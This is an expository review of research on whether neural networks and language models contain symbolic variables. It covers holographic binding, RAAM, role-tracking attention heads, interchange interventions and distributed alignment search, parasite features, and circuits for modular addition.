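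*Holographic* representations are a good approximation of tensor products. They multiply every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, as a tensor product does, and then add the products along diagonals that wrap around the matrix. Two lists of 1,000 numbers therefore combine into another list of 1,000, so the size no longer grows with each binding, but readout becomes noisy. For example, undoing "eat" and "apple" in the combined vector for "John eats an apple" gives something close to the vector for John. The basic version also ignores the order in which it combines things, so it needs an extra shuffling step for nested structures.

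Ferrone and Zanzotto are less optimistic about networks that learn to combine words while training on a task, because the training does not reward keeping the words recoverable. They leave the question open for transformers, where any concatenative structure is spread across the whole network.

### Acting on a whole sentence at once

David Chalmers gave a more positive reason for wanting distributed structures. As Ferrone and Zanzotto summarize his view, a network can reason "holistically", making a decision about part of what it has stored without first retrieving that part. A symbolic program, by contrast, has to step past the first three items of a list to reach the fourth.

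Blank and colleagues tested this with a network called RAAM, which Pollack had designed to store lists and trees. They and Chalmers regard it as a direct counterexample to the claim that networks lack useful structure. RAAM reads a sentence one word at a time. At each step, it compresses the new word and its record of the earlier words into 30 numbers, from which it must be able to restore both. After the last word, those 30 numbers represent the whole sentence.

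After training on 100 short sentences such as "cheetah chase tarzan", RAAM could decode all of them and 80 of 100 new grammatical ones, but only 35% of a set of ungrammatical ones such as "eat tree eat". An ordinary list would store the ungrammatical sentences just as well as the grammatical ones, but RAAM had saved space by relying on which words normally go together.

A separate network learned to convert the 30 numbers for "X chase Y" into the 30 numbers for "Y flee X" without decoding the sentence into words. After training on 16 pairs of sentences, it converted seven of eight new ones correctly. Its only mistake was to turn "junglebeast chase chimp" into "chimp flee cheetah".

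Another test went worse. Blank and colleagues trained a network to detect sentences with the same noun in both positions, such as "bigfoot see bigfoot". It succeeded with new combinations of familiar nouns and verbs, but it failed to detect the match in any sentence that repeated "tarzan" or "jane", which had never appeared twice in a training sentence. A symbolic program would compare the contents of two slots, so it wouldn't need experience with particular names. This is the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted. Blank and colleagues suspected that their grammar was too simple to make the network represent a noun similarly in both positions, and that a richer one might have helped.

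Blank and colleagues place models on three dimensions: how a model represents single items, how it combines them and how its operations work. Copycat, a program that solves analogies such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?", builds fairly conventional symbolic structures, but does so through hundreds of small independent processes without central control. On this view, no single border separates symbolic models from networks, and whether they differ in complexity or in kind can depend on the dimension.

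Context is a harder problem for translation. Fodor and Pylyshyn quote Smolensky as expecting a network to represent "coffee" differently in "can with coffee", "tree with coffee" and "man with coffee". If so, no single pattern corresponds exactly to a symbol for coffee. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that reasoning depends on words keeping their meaning. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This conclusion doesn't follow if "slower" has only similar meanings in the two premises, rather than the same meaning.

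The reply shows that something has to stay constant, but it needn't be the entire pattern. Variation in the pattern matters only if it changes what the network does next, and whether it does depends on the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, small movements along the model's circle of weekdays don't seem to affect later layers.

### Attention heads that work on roles

More recent evidence comes from language models that nobody designed to have structured representations. A popular test uses two patterns, ABA and ABB. A model that follows the pattern of the first three words should continue "cup moon cup tree fish" with "tree", and "cup moon moon tree fish" with "fish". The words are arbitrary, so the model has to use the relations between them.

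*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) describes a 2025 study of this ability in pretrained language models by Yang and colleagues, who found three types of attention head that work together. *Symbol abstraction heads* convert each word into its role, A or B, according to which other words it matches. *Symbolic induction heads* then continue the pattern of roles, and *retrieval heads* find the word that fills the predicted role. The induction heads work on the roles alone, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn's tape machine applies its rule to any P and Q.

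The models may have developed such heads because the transformer's design favors them, since attention lets one position in a text refer to another. Or they may have developed them because such heads help predict the training data. To find out, Li and Webb trained networks from scratch on the two patterns, using arbitrary tokens in place of words.

One transformer the size of GPT-2 Small has three symbol abstraction heads in an early layer. From the third token, these heads attend to whichever earlier token matches it. Their outputs are similar for examples with the same pattern, even when the tokens differ. To check that the heads carried the pattern and not the token, researchers swapped activations between examples that ended in the same token but followed different patterns, and the model's answers shifted accordingly.

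The network applied the pattern differently from Yang and colleagues' models. It stored the fourth and fifth tokens in separate A and B subspaces, then rotated them so that the correct one ended up where the output layer reads. It had no induction or retrieval heads. A simple classifier trained on one pattern and tested on the other shows this change. In the first five layers, it detected a token's role in every case. From the eighth layer on, it detected whether the token was the correct answer.

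### Swapping the role

Li and Webb's main test is an intervention on the third token, whose role distinguishes the two patterns. They averaged the activations at that position over 1,000 ABA examples to get a vector e_A, and over 1,000 ABB examples to get e_B. Given a new ABA example, they changed the activation z in every layer to

z − e_A + e_B

and left the tokens alone. If the network has a variable for the role that doesn't depend on the tokens, it should now answer as if the pattern were ABB. The *flip rate* is the share of examples in which it does so.

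They then varied the training data. In one series, they tied some tokens to a single role, so that each appeared only as A or only as B during training. When every token was tied, the network could identify the pattern from the third token alone, without comparing it with the others. The flip rate fell from 98% with no tied tokens to near 0% with all tokens tied, although every network in the series answered ordinary test examples almost perfectly.

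The difference appeared when the researchers reversed the roles of the tied tokens. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks trained on fully tied tokens failed, because what they had learned about each token was now wrong. With a much larger vocabulary, networks passed at every level of tying.

Vocabulary size also affected the flip rate directly:

| Training condition | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens, 2 patterns | 0% |
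| 100 tokens, 2 patterns | 5% |
| 100 tokens, 10 patterns | 95% |
| 500 tokens or more, 2 patterns | close to 100% |

A likely reason is that 50 tokens form only 2,450 ordered pairs, few enough for a network to learn more or less one by one, whereas 10,000 tokens form about 100 million. The extra patterns in the third row, such as ABCBA, presumably make shortcuts less useful in a similar way.

Li and Webb measured these rates when each network first reached 95% accuracy. With 50 or 100 tokens, training for much longer also made the flip rate rise sharply. In one comparison with 50 tokens, the rise took about 6.5 times as long as reaching 95% accuracy. A much smaller transformer, with two layers instead of 12, learned the task more slowly but had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it reached that accuracy. It may have been too small to learn the shortcut.

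The design of the network mattered far less. They removed several features of the transformer that might favor symbolic processing, including attention's separate query, key and value vectors. Flip rates stayed at 100% in two of the three modified versions and averaged about 90% in the third. They also trained a plain multilayer network without attention, which received all the tokens as one long vector. Its flip rate reached 100% in all five runs, although it needed about 40,000 training steps to learn the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Tying tokens to roles lowered the plain network's flip rate in the same way.

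Li and Webb found a similar result for binding. In "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the correct continuation is "tall". Feng and Steinhardt had suggested that language models solve such tasks by adding the same abstract identifier, or tag, to a person and their attribute, so that "Bob" and "tall" both carry the tag for the second pair. When Li and Webb swapped the tags at the final token, both the transformer and the plain network gave the other person's attribute every time, even for names not used to estimate the tags. The swap had this effect only 44% of the time when tokens had fixed roles in training, and 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five.

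These experiments partly vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn, who said that nothing in a network's architecture guarantees systematic behavior. The same architecture produced both systematic and unsystematic networks. But they were wrong if they thought that only a deliberately built symbolic machine could avoid this problem, because ordinary training produced a role variable once the data made the alternatives work less well. Two networks with the same design and test scores can therefore differ in whether they contain symbolic variables, depending on what they trained on and for how long.

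A flip rate of zero doesn't prove that the network has no variable, because the test adds a difference of averages and could miss a role that the network encodes in a more complicated way. A plain network has no separate positions, so Li and Webb had to add the difference to its entire hidden vector. The result shows that a direction independent of the tokens controls the answer, but not how the network computes with that direction, which they call an open question. They also don't know what would happen to the delay between the shortcut and the role variable in a large model with mixed training data.

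### Symbols as a description of the problem

Language models now do many things that people once took as proof of symbols in the mind. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) that such behavior is therefore no longer good evidence for symbols. One model wrote a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination it almost certainly never saw in training. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data.

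They propose that symbols and networks belong to different levels of explanation, a distinction they borrow from the vision scientist David Marr. Marr compared two ways of explaining how birds fly. Aerodynamics explains what any wing has to achieve, and feathers and muscles explain how a bird achieves it. Similarly, grammar and logic may describe the problem that a mind or a network has to solve, while the network's numerical processes approximate the solution. Language models train on English, computer code and mathematics, which all have symbolic structure, so it would be natural for the models to approximate symbolic rules without containing them.

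This would explain why training matters so much. Griffiths and colleagues cite studies in which networks trained on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalize systematically. *Meta-learning* works better. It gives a network practice at generalizing from a few examples by training it on a long series of small tasks, each with new rules. Even small networks trained this way combine rules much as people do and make some of the same mistakes. People are not perfectly logical either. Like language models, they judge an argument's validity partly by how believable its conclusion is.

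Griffiths and colleagues concede that capital letters, misspellings or a change of tone can lead a model to give an unsafe answer it would otherwise refuse to give. They also concede that the statistics of the training data can interfere with systematic reasoning. Image generators sometimes attach a property to the wrong object, which is a failure of binding, or make mistakes when a request combines many attributes. They add that language models needed trillions of words of training, whereas a person learns a language from an estimated 10 to 100 million. Some of these examples involve old models, but the sensitivity to irrelevant details is what one would expect from a system that approximates a rule.

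If symbols describe only the problem, a symbolic account of the network itself will always be approximate, which was roughly Smolensky's position in 1988. But Li and Webb's networks with tied tokens showed that correct answers on ordinary tests can't establish this. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Webb, accept that networks might implement symbolic systems, or might differ so much from them that talk of symbols is useless, but they expect the truth to lie in between.

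One of their examples may illustrate that middle. To continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", GPT-2 uses a circuit in which some attention heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name. Similar heads turn up in other tasks and other languages, as reusable parts of a program would. But small changes to the sentence's grammar can stop the circuit from working. A programmer's rule for finding the recipient would work for all of these sentences, so the model seems to have symbol-like parts but not the general rule that a programmer could build from them.

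## How symbolic variables are matched to a trained network, and when the match means little

Even where a language model has symbol-like attention heads, correct answers can't tell us which variables it uses. Researchers therefore write down the variables they expect, look for a part of the network that corresponds to each one, and check whether changing that part has the effect that the symbolic model predicts. A common test case is the same-or-different task, which asks whether

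(x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4)

The expected variables are again B1 and B2, the results of the two comparisons in parentheses.

### Swapping a variable between two inputs

Suppose that every input is 0 or 1. In a simplified version of a network that Geiger and colleagues constructed by hand, the first layer has four neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

If x1 and x2 are the same, h1 and h2 are both 0. Otherwise, one of them is 1 and the other is 0. So p = h1 + h2 is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it doesn't, and q = h3 + h4 works the same way for the last pair. The next layer computes ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p), which is 0 (for yes) when p and q are equal and 1 (for no) when they differ.

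We test whether h1 and h2 hold B1 by running the network on two inputs, a *base* and a *source*, and copying the source's values of h1 and h2 into the base's run. This is an *interchange intervention*. Let the base be (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source (0, 1, 0, 0). The network answers no to both, because exactly one pair matches in each. If h1 and h2 hold B1, the network should now process the base as if its first pair didn't match. The base's last pair doesn't match either, so the symbolic model predicts yes. In the network, p changes to 1 and q stays at 1, so the output is 0, which means yes.

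The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's answer after the swap matches the symbolic model's. Here it is 100%.

### Learning a rotation

Training rarely gives each variable its own neurons. Suppose that another network stores p and q in a layer of two neurons, rotated in the same way as a and b:

n1 = (p − q)/√2

n2 = (p + q)/√2

The network still answers every question correctly, but if we swap single neurons, B1 seems to be missing. The answer depends only on whether n1 is zero. If we swap n1, the network gives the source's original answer, and if we swap n2, it keeps the base's. There are 16 ways to combine the values of p and q in the base with those in the source, and we can check them all:

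| Part taken from the source | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|
| n1 | 50% |
| n2 | 50% |
| n1 and n2 | 50% |
| p, after rotating the layer back | 100% |

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns such a rotation from examples, as follows:

1. Write a symbolic model and use it to work out the correct answer after each swap.
2. Choose a layer of the network and the number of dimensions that the variable should occupy.
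3. Start with a random rotation R. Rotate the activations of the base and the source, copy the chosen dimensions from the source to the base, and rotate the result back.
4. Let the rest of the network run, and compare its answer with the symbolic model's.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the correct answer more probable, without changing the network's weights.
6. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

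If D is a matrix that keeps the chosen dimensions and sets the others to zero, the activation vector after the swap is

h_new = R⁻¹[(I − D)·R·h_base + D·R·h_source]

This explains why the researchers Geiger and colleagues discuss found B1 and B2 only after rotating a layer of their trained network. Grant, Goodman and McClelland, in their work on number variables, allow linear maps that stretch the activations as well as rotate them, and this difference matters.

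### Any algorithm in any network

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. It also allows maps that bend and rearrange the activation space in complicated ways, as long as they are reversible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that with no further restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered, as texts and digital images can.
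- No layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Most large networks come close to meeting the first four conditions. The proof works because each input produces a distinct activation vector. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore convert each vector into the values that the algorithm's variables would have for that input. After a swap, the map only has to convert the new combination of values back into an activation vector that leads to the required answer, and the third condition guarantees that one exists.

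Geiger and colleagues give an example of how a map can supply structure that a system lacks. A circuit has a variable D1 for whether the first two inputs are the same, but nothing else uses it. A second variable, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. We can define B1 as D1, and B2 as "D1 and D2 agree". This translation is reversible and always gives the correct values, with B1 showing whether the first two inputs are the same and B2 whether the last two are. But to set B1 to no while leaving B2 alone, we have to set D1 to no and also give D2 a new rule, which makes it yes exactly when the last two inputs differ. The circuit has no step that compares B1 with B2, so our intervention has to add the effect of that comparison.

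*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also tests whether such maps can be learned in practice, by training a network with three layers of 16 neurons on the same-or-different task and comparing three kinds of map. Single neurons generally gave the worst match. Rotations worked well in the earlier layers but much less well in the third. A reversible neural network matched B1 and B2 almost perfectly in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. This map also reached more than 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

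One algorithm, which copies x1 into a variable and then computes the answer in a single step, stayed near 50% with every map. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists, but further tests suggested the reversible network was too small to learn it.

Language models from the Pythia family had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. The proposed variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Complicated maps reached 100% accuracy on models of every size with random weights. These models couldn't do the task, so they didn't even meet the theorem's fifth condition. Any ability to use the order of the names must have come largely from the map.

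Training did make a difference to how complicated the map had to be. The largest model tested, with 410 million weights, began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps:

| Map | Match with the 410-million-weight model |
|---|---|
| Rotation | improved along with the model's own performance; nearly perfect only after full training |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | became perfect as training went on |
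| Reversible network, 4 layers | nearly perfect for most of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 8 layers | nearly perfect from the start |

### Why the complexity of the map matters

With a large enough lookup table that pairs each recipe with a passage of law, anyone could translate a cookbook into a country's tax code without error. Nobody would conclude that the cookbook is about taxes, because the table contains all the law.

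The same applies to a network. Specifying a rotation of a 16-neuron layer takes 120 numbers, however many inputs the network receives, but the map in the proof may need a separate entry for every input. The claim that a network contains B1 is therefore incomplete unless we also say how complicated a map we needed to find B1. A trained language model differs from a random one in needing a much simpler map.

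This affects the larger question too. If the difference between networks and symbolic models were only one of complexity whenever an exact translation exists, the theorem would settle the matter for almost every network, including ones that use no concept we would recognize. A useful translation has to be short enough that the network, and not the translation, does most of the work. (An exact translation into a decision tree can fail for a similar reason, because of its size.)

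The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already argued that implementing a computation is trivial if we may match physical states to computational states however we like. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger and colleagues point out that the new theorem is a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because its matches also satisfy causal requirements.

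### Three ways to restrict the map

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps, including rotations. This makes sense because a neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum, so it can easily read a variable that lies along a direction. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) uses only linear maps because success with a non-linear one proves less. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear form.

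Some small networks store variables in ways that a linear map could miss. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. The direction of a vector stored which symbol it was, and its approximate length stored the symbol's position in the list. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* leans toward linear maps for the name task because their accuracy followed the model's own performance most closely, but it acknowledges that it can't justify this preference formally. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have learned part of the task too.

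We could also require the map to work on new inputs. The complicated maps for the Pythia models passed the ordinary test on new sentences, but failed when the sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in the maps' training. This is strong evidence that the maps had partly memorized the names. The result of such a test therefore depends on how different the new inputs are.

Geiger and colleagues mainly emphasize generalization. They accept that a match through any reversible map is enough for a network to implement an algorithm, because we can use the match to control the network in the algorithm's terms, but they deny that it always explains the network's behavior. For example, suppose a child can do the same-or-different task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that the child computes B1 and B2. We would then expect the child to succeed with up and down arrows in place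 of faces. A map that fits only the shapes and faces we tried gives us no reason to expect this. They also cite a study by Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

This is a sensible position, but if implementing an algorithm is so easy, we still have to settle which implementations explain anything. The answer depends partly on what we want to predict.

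A third approach is to add up the lengths of the algorithm's description, the map's description and a list of the cases they get wrong, and prefer the combination with the shortest total. Geiger and colleagues think compact algorithms are good candidates because neural networks and people both seem to generalize in ways that favor short descriptions. There is also some evidence that networks begin to generalize when an algorithm replaces their memorized answers.

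Researchers had a similar argument about *probes*, which are classifiers trained to detect a concept in a network's activations. A powerful probe can itself learn the concept, just as a powerful map can learn a task. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorize, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and choosing the probe with the shortest description. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that debate was never resolved, and no one has a principled rule for how much extra accuracy would justify a more complicated map.

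### Parasite features

The problem remains even when the map is linear. In 2026, Sutter and colleagues described how a linear map can find a variable that the network doesn't use, which they call a *parasite feature*.

In their example, a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". One direction in its activations controls whether the verb is plural. If we add a neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, the neuron can't affect anything the model writes. Yet a search can find a direction that appears to make the subject's gender control whether the verb is plural.

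We can see how with two numbers, one for the gender neuron and one for the direction that controls the verb. Suppose that "The man next to the counter" gives (−2, −1), "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1), and the verb is plural if the second number is positive. Both sentences correctly get "is". Now take the direction halfway between the two axes, (1, 1)/√2, and swap what lies along it from the woman's sentence into the man's. The sentences differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the swap adds

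(4/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (2, 2)

to the man's activations. They become (0, 1), and the verb changes to "are". The difference between the sentences came entirely from gender, but the swap moved some of it onto the direction for number.

With a rotation, this works only if the gap between men and women is large enough. A general linear map can read along one direction and write along another:

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)]·w

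Here r is the direction the map reads and w is the direction it changes. The only requirement is that r · w = 1. In a rotation, r and w are the same. If the gender neuron took only the values −0.1 and 0.1, we could choose r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 10). The swap would then add (0.2, 2) to the man's activations and still make the verb plural.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists if one direction separates two groups of inputs, a different direction controls the output, and the groups are far enough apart relative to the variation within them. The two directions can be unrelated. They also prove a version for rotations, under stricter conditions.

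### Agreement and addition in real language models

Sutter and colleagues then looked for parasite features in existing models, without adding any neurons. They used a map that rotates the activations and then stretches just two of the resulting dimensions. With this map, they could use the subject's gender to control the number of the verb in the one-billion-weight Pythia model. A rotation alone was less effective there, but it did about as well in GPT-2 Medium. In that model's best layer, the rotation raised the probability of the intended verb form relative to the other form about 12-fold.

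No linguist would propose that gender controls number in English, so this parasite wouldn't mislead anyone. Their arithmetic example is more worrying. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. An established benchmark for interpretability methods treats this carry as a variable that a language model could plausibly use. If Llama 3.1 8B uses it, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Researchers had failed to find the carry with rotations, but seemed to find it with the slightly more flexible map.

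Three further tests suggest that the match was parasitic:

- Removing the two dimensions that the map had found lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.
- The same kind of map could use the carry to change the answer by 1, 2 or any other amount up to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy each time. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth 3.
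- Sutter and colleagues moved the activations to many points in the plane that the map had found. Sums with and without a carry differed in one direction, but the answer changed in the perpendicular direction.

When they ran the last test on genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, respectively.

The first result is weaker than it looks, because language models can sometimes compensate when researchers remove a part the model normally uses. Sutter and colleagues also accept that the model may represent a carry non-linearly. But the second result would be hard to explain if the map had simply found a carry the model already represented.

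A high interchange intervention accuracy can't rule out a parasite because, as Muratore and Mathis observe, the score depends only on the answer the algorithm gives after an intervention, not on its inner workings. Their own method uses no algorithm. The researcher lists the possible answers and specifies which one a swap should produce. For a multiple-choice question, for example, a swap should move the model's choice to the position of the source's correct option. On the same benchmark, this method did about as well as the usual search with comparable data and training. So a high score shows that we can control an answer through part of the network, but it is weaker evidence for any particular algorithm.

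### Activations that the network never produces

The swap in the gender example left the extra neuron at 0, although without a swap its value is always −2 or 2. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied this side effect in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a network's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and so outside the disc. The paper proves that enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside almost any shape, except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

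They also found activations outside the normal range in practice, after three common types of intervention, including a version of DAS. This is harmless if the unusual part of a vector lies in a direction that later layers ignore. But the unusual part can also activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, and this pathway may happen to produce the answer the researcher predicted.

Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the search to keep the new activations closer to normal ones, and they could reduce the difference without losing accuracy. The penalty may not remove every parasitic swap because, as Sutter and colleagues note, such a swap can produce an activation that the network also reaches naturally from different inputs.

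### Learning from a partial match

Most searches on real models end with an accuracy well above chance but below 100%, which is hard to interpret. The network might use the proposed variable but sometimes get its value wrong. In a network for the same-or-different task, for example, an unusual pair of different objects might produce the state that normally means "the same", leading the network to answer wrongly. We could get a perfect match by adding an exception for that pair to the symbolic model, but Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler model may explain more, because it lets us identify the network's answer as a mistake.

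Or the network might use a different variable. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 to compute

(o1 and o2) or o3

where each of the three conditions is true half the time. They searched for a variable holding the final answer and found a candidate in an early position, with an accuracy of about 78%. To see where it failed, they tested pairs of inputs, linked the pairs for which the swaps worked in both directions, and looked for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs had links.

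The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "o1 and o2" was true. This suggests that the candidate held only o3. If so, a swap fails only when o3 is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "o1 and o2". That happens in 1/2 × 3/8, or about 19%, of cases, so we would expect an accuracy of 81%. The measured accuracy was close to this, so the partial match was mostly a good match with another variable.

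Li and colleagues then added "o1 and o2" to the symbolic model and repeated the process, which led them to o1. They thus recovered the whole structure starting from only the output. They could also rule out "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)", a different calculation that always gives the same answer.

The method was also informative in two pretrained models. In one test, Gemma 2 2B read ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and had to say who did a particular thing. The proposed variable was the position of the relevant statement. Overall, only 24% of the pairs had links, but the variable worked well for the first three statements and the last one. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features could pick out new inputs for which the match held, and swaps among those inputs were 98% accurate.

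In the other test, researchers trained a map to isolate the language spoken in a city from other facts that Llama 3.1 8B encodes about the city. The map's accuracy was 14.3%, but it rose to about 98% within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. The higher figure may be misleading, because copying the language of one English-speaking city into another should change nothing, so a swap that had no effect would also pass.

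Someone still has to propose a variable before the approach can be used, and Li and colleagues mostly tested one variable at a time. They expect large groups to be harder to find when several variables interact, because small errors add up.

### Which changes of description preserve a variable

Different training runs can represent the same concepts along different directions, as happens with sparse autoencoders. This raises the question of whether a group of dimensions matched to a concept in one run still matches it in another. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) answer this for representations that divide into blocks, with one concept per block.

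Every match provably survives a change that only rearranges values within each block, in any reversible way, or moves dimensions to new places. Interventions on whole blocks keep their meaning as long as we track where each block has gone. Any change that mixes blocks in another way breaks at least one possible match.

Their counterexample resembles the circuit with D1 and D2. Suppose we have two yes-or-no variables, x1 and x2, and we replace x1 with y1, which is 1 when x1 and x2 differ. To set x1 to 0, we now have to set y1 to whatever value x2 has instead of to a fixed value, although the new description contains exactly the same information as the old one.

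The theorem supports interpreting a group of related features, or block, as a unit, since the individual dimensions inside it may be arbitrary. For some kinds of models, mathematicians had already proved that training can recover the blocks up to changes to those dimensions. But Zaghw and colleagues start from blocks that already match their concepts. Their result can show that a match will carry over to another description of the network, but a parasitic match would carry over just as well.

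## How far trained models have been understood from their internal structure

Even a genuine match between a variable and part of a network covers only one step of one task. Understanding a trained model could mean describing its parts, explaining one of its behaviors, or explaining everything it does. Descriptions of parts are the easiest to produce and count, but fewer than 2% of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons fit them well. A complete set of accurate descriptions would still not explain how the neurons work together to finish a sentence.

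### Addition on a circle

Researchers have explained few learned behaviors as thoroughly as *modular addition*, in which sums wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, summarize the algorithm they found. The network places each number at an angle on a circle, adds the two angles and reads off the answer. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is the same as 60, the angle for 2. Adding the angles requires multiplication, because

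cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

and a transformer's attention can multiply.

Zhong and colleagues trained a similar network with fixed attention, to add numbers from 0 to 58. It also placed the numbers on circles, but it seemed to use the point halfway between them. For 8 and 6 on the clock, this point lies at 210 degrees, and doubling the angle gives 420 again. They called this method the Pizza, because the halfway points lie inside the circle like toppings, and the earlier one the Clock. If a, b and c are the angles of the two inputs and a possible answer, the methods give that answer these scores:

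Clock: cos(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos((a − b)/2)| · cos(a + b − c)

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is zero when the inputs are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, for example, the center is the midpoint between 1 and 7 and also between 2 and 8, so the midpoint doesn't show whether the sum is 8 or 10. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. Llama 3.1 8B similarly divides addition among clusters of neurons.

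On each of the three circles, the Pizza formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation in this network's scores. The Clock formula accounted for about 75%, so a formula can fit the scores fairly well even if it describes the wrong method.

This result challenged the hope that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar circuits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes another setback for this hope. One group of researchers had proposed a general algorithm for a family of such tasks, but a second group found a different algorithm in networks trained under the same conditions to combine permutations.

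In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, grouped the neurons by the circle they work on, and examined each group as a whole. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of a group's variation, and the activations filled the same disc. They conclude that both networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock, though possible in theory, doesn't arise naturally.

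They also describe an account that covers many network designs, in which each circle narrows down the possible answers, much as remainders do. A number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 5 can only be 11. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the circles arise. A network's random starting weights determine which circle each neuron ends up with, and the neurons together cover the full range the task needs.

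In all of these accounts of modular addition, the variables are angles on circles. The accounts differ on how the network combines the angles, so a network's variables may be easier to establish than its algorithm. But each proposed algorithm is short enough to write down, so this is a good example of a distributed representation with a compact symbolic description.

### A network with 432 weights

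The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, has set a stricter standard for explaining a whole model. ARC's *AlgZoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters*, published in January 2026, describes tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. To explain a network by this standard, one has to calculate its accuracy from its weights instead of measuring it on examples. The calculation should be at least as efficient as testing the network on random lists.

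For a *full* understanding, ARC also counts how many surprising facts the explanation relies on. A yes-or-no fact that could equally well have gone the other way counts as one bit. The total should be no more than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the network. For a network with ten weights that handles lists of two numbers, the count was as follows:

- the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of four weights was larger than 1 in size: 14 bits
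- which of two coefficients was larger, in four regions of the input space: 4 bits
- a match between two coefficients to within one part in 2,048, in two other regions: 22 bits

ARC thinks training plausibly supplied about 40 bits. The calculation also predicted one error in about 13,000 lists, very close to the measured rate.

The exact translation of a deep network into a decision tree does not meet this standard, because checking all the regions one by one would take more bits than the weights contain.

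| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | nearly 100% | full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | incomplete |

ARC made some progress on the largest of these networks. One way to find the second-largest number is to work out what the maximum would be without each item. In the list 3, 9, 5, leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 5. Five of the network's 16 neurons keep track of approximate maximums, some of which leave out an item. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate, better than the trained one. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many connections, and ARC couldn't match them to anything in its own design. People can therefore know a good algorithm for a task without knowing how a trained network does it.

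The model has only 432 weights, so their number can't be the main obstacle to understanding the model. Much of the difficulty must come from how the neurons interact.

### Circuits in language models

Researchers usually try to explain one narrow behavior of a language model at a time. The circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete the sentence about John, Mary and the drink involves more than two dozen attention heads, according to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Leo Gao, 2025). The study that found this circuit didn't try to explain the layers between the heads.

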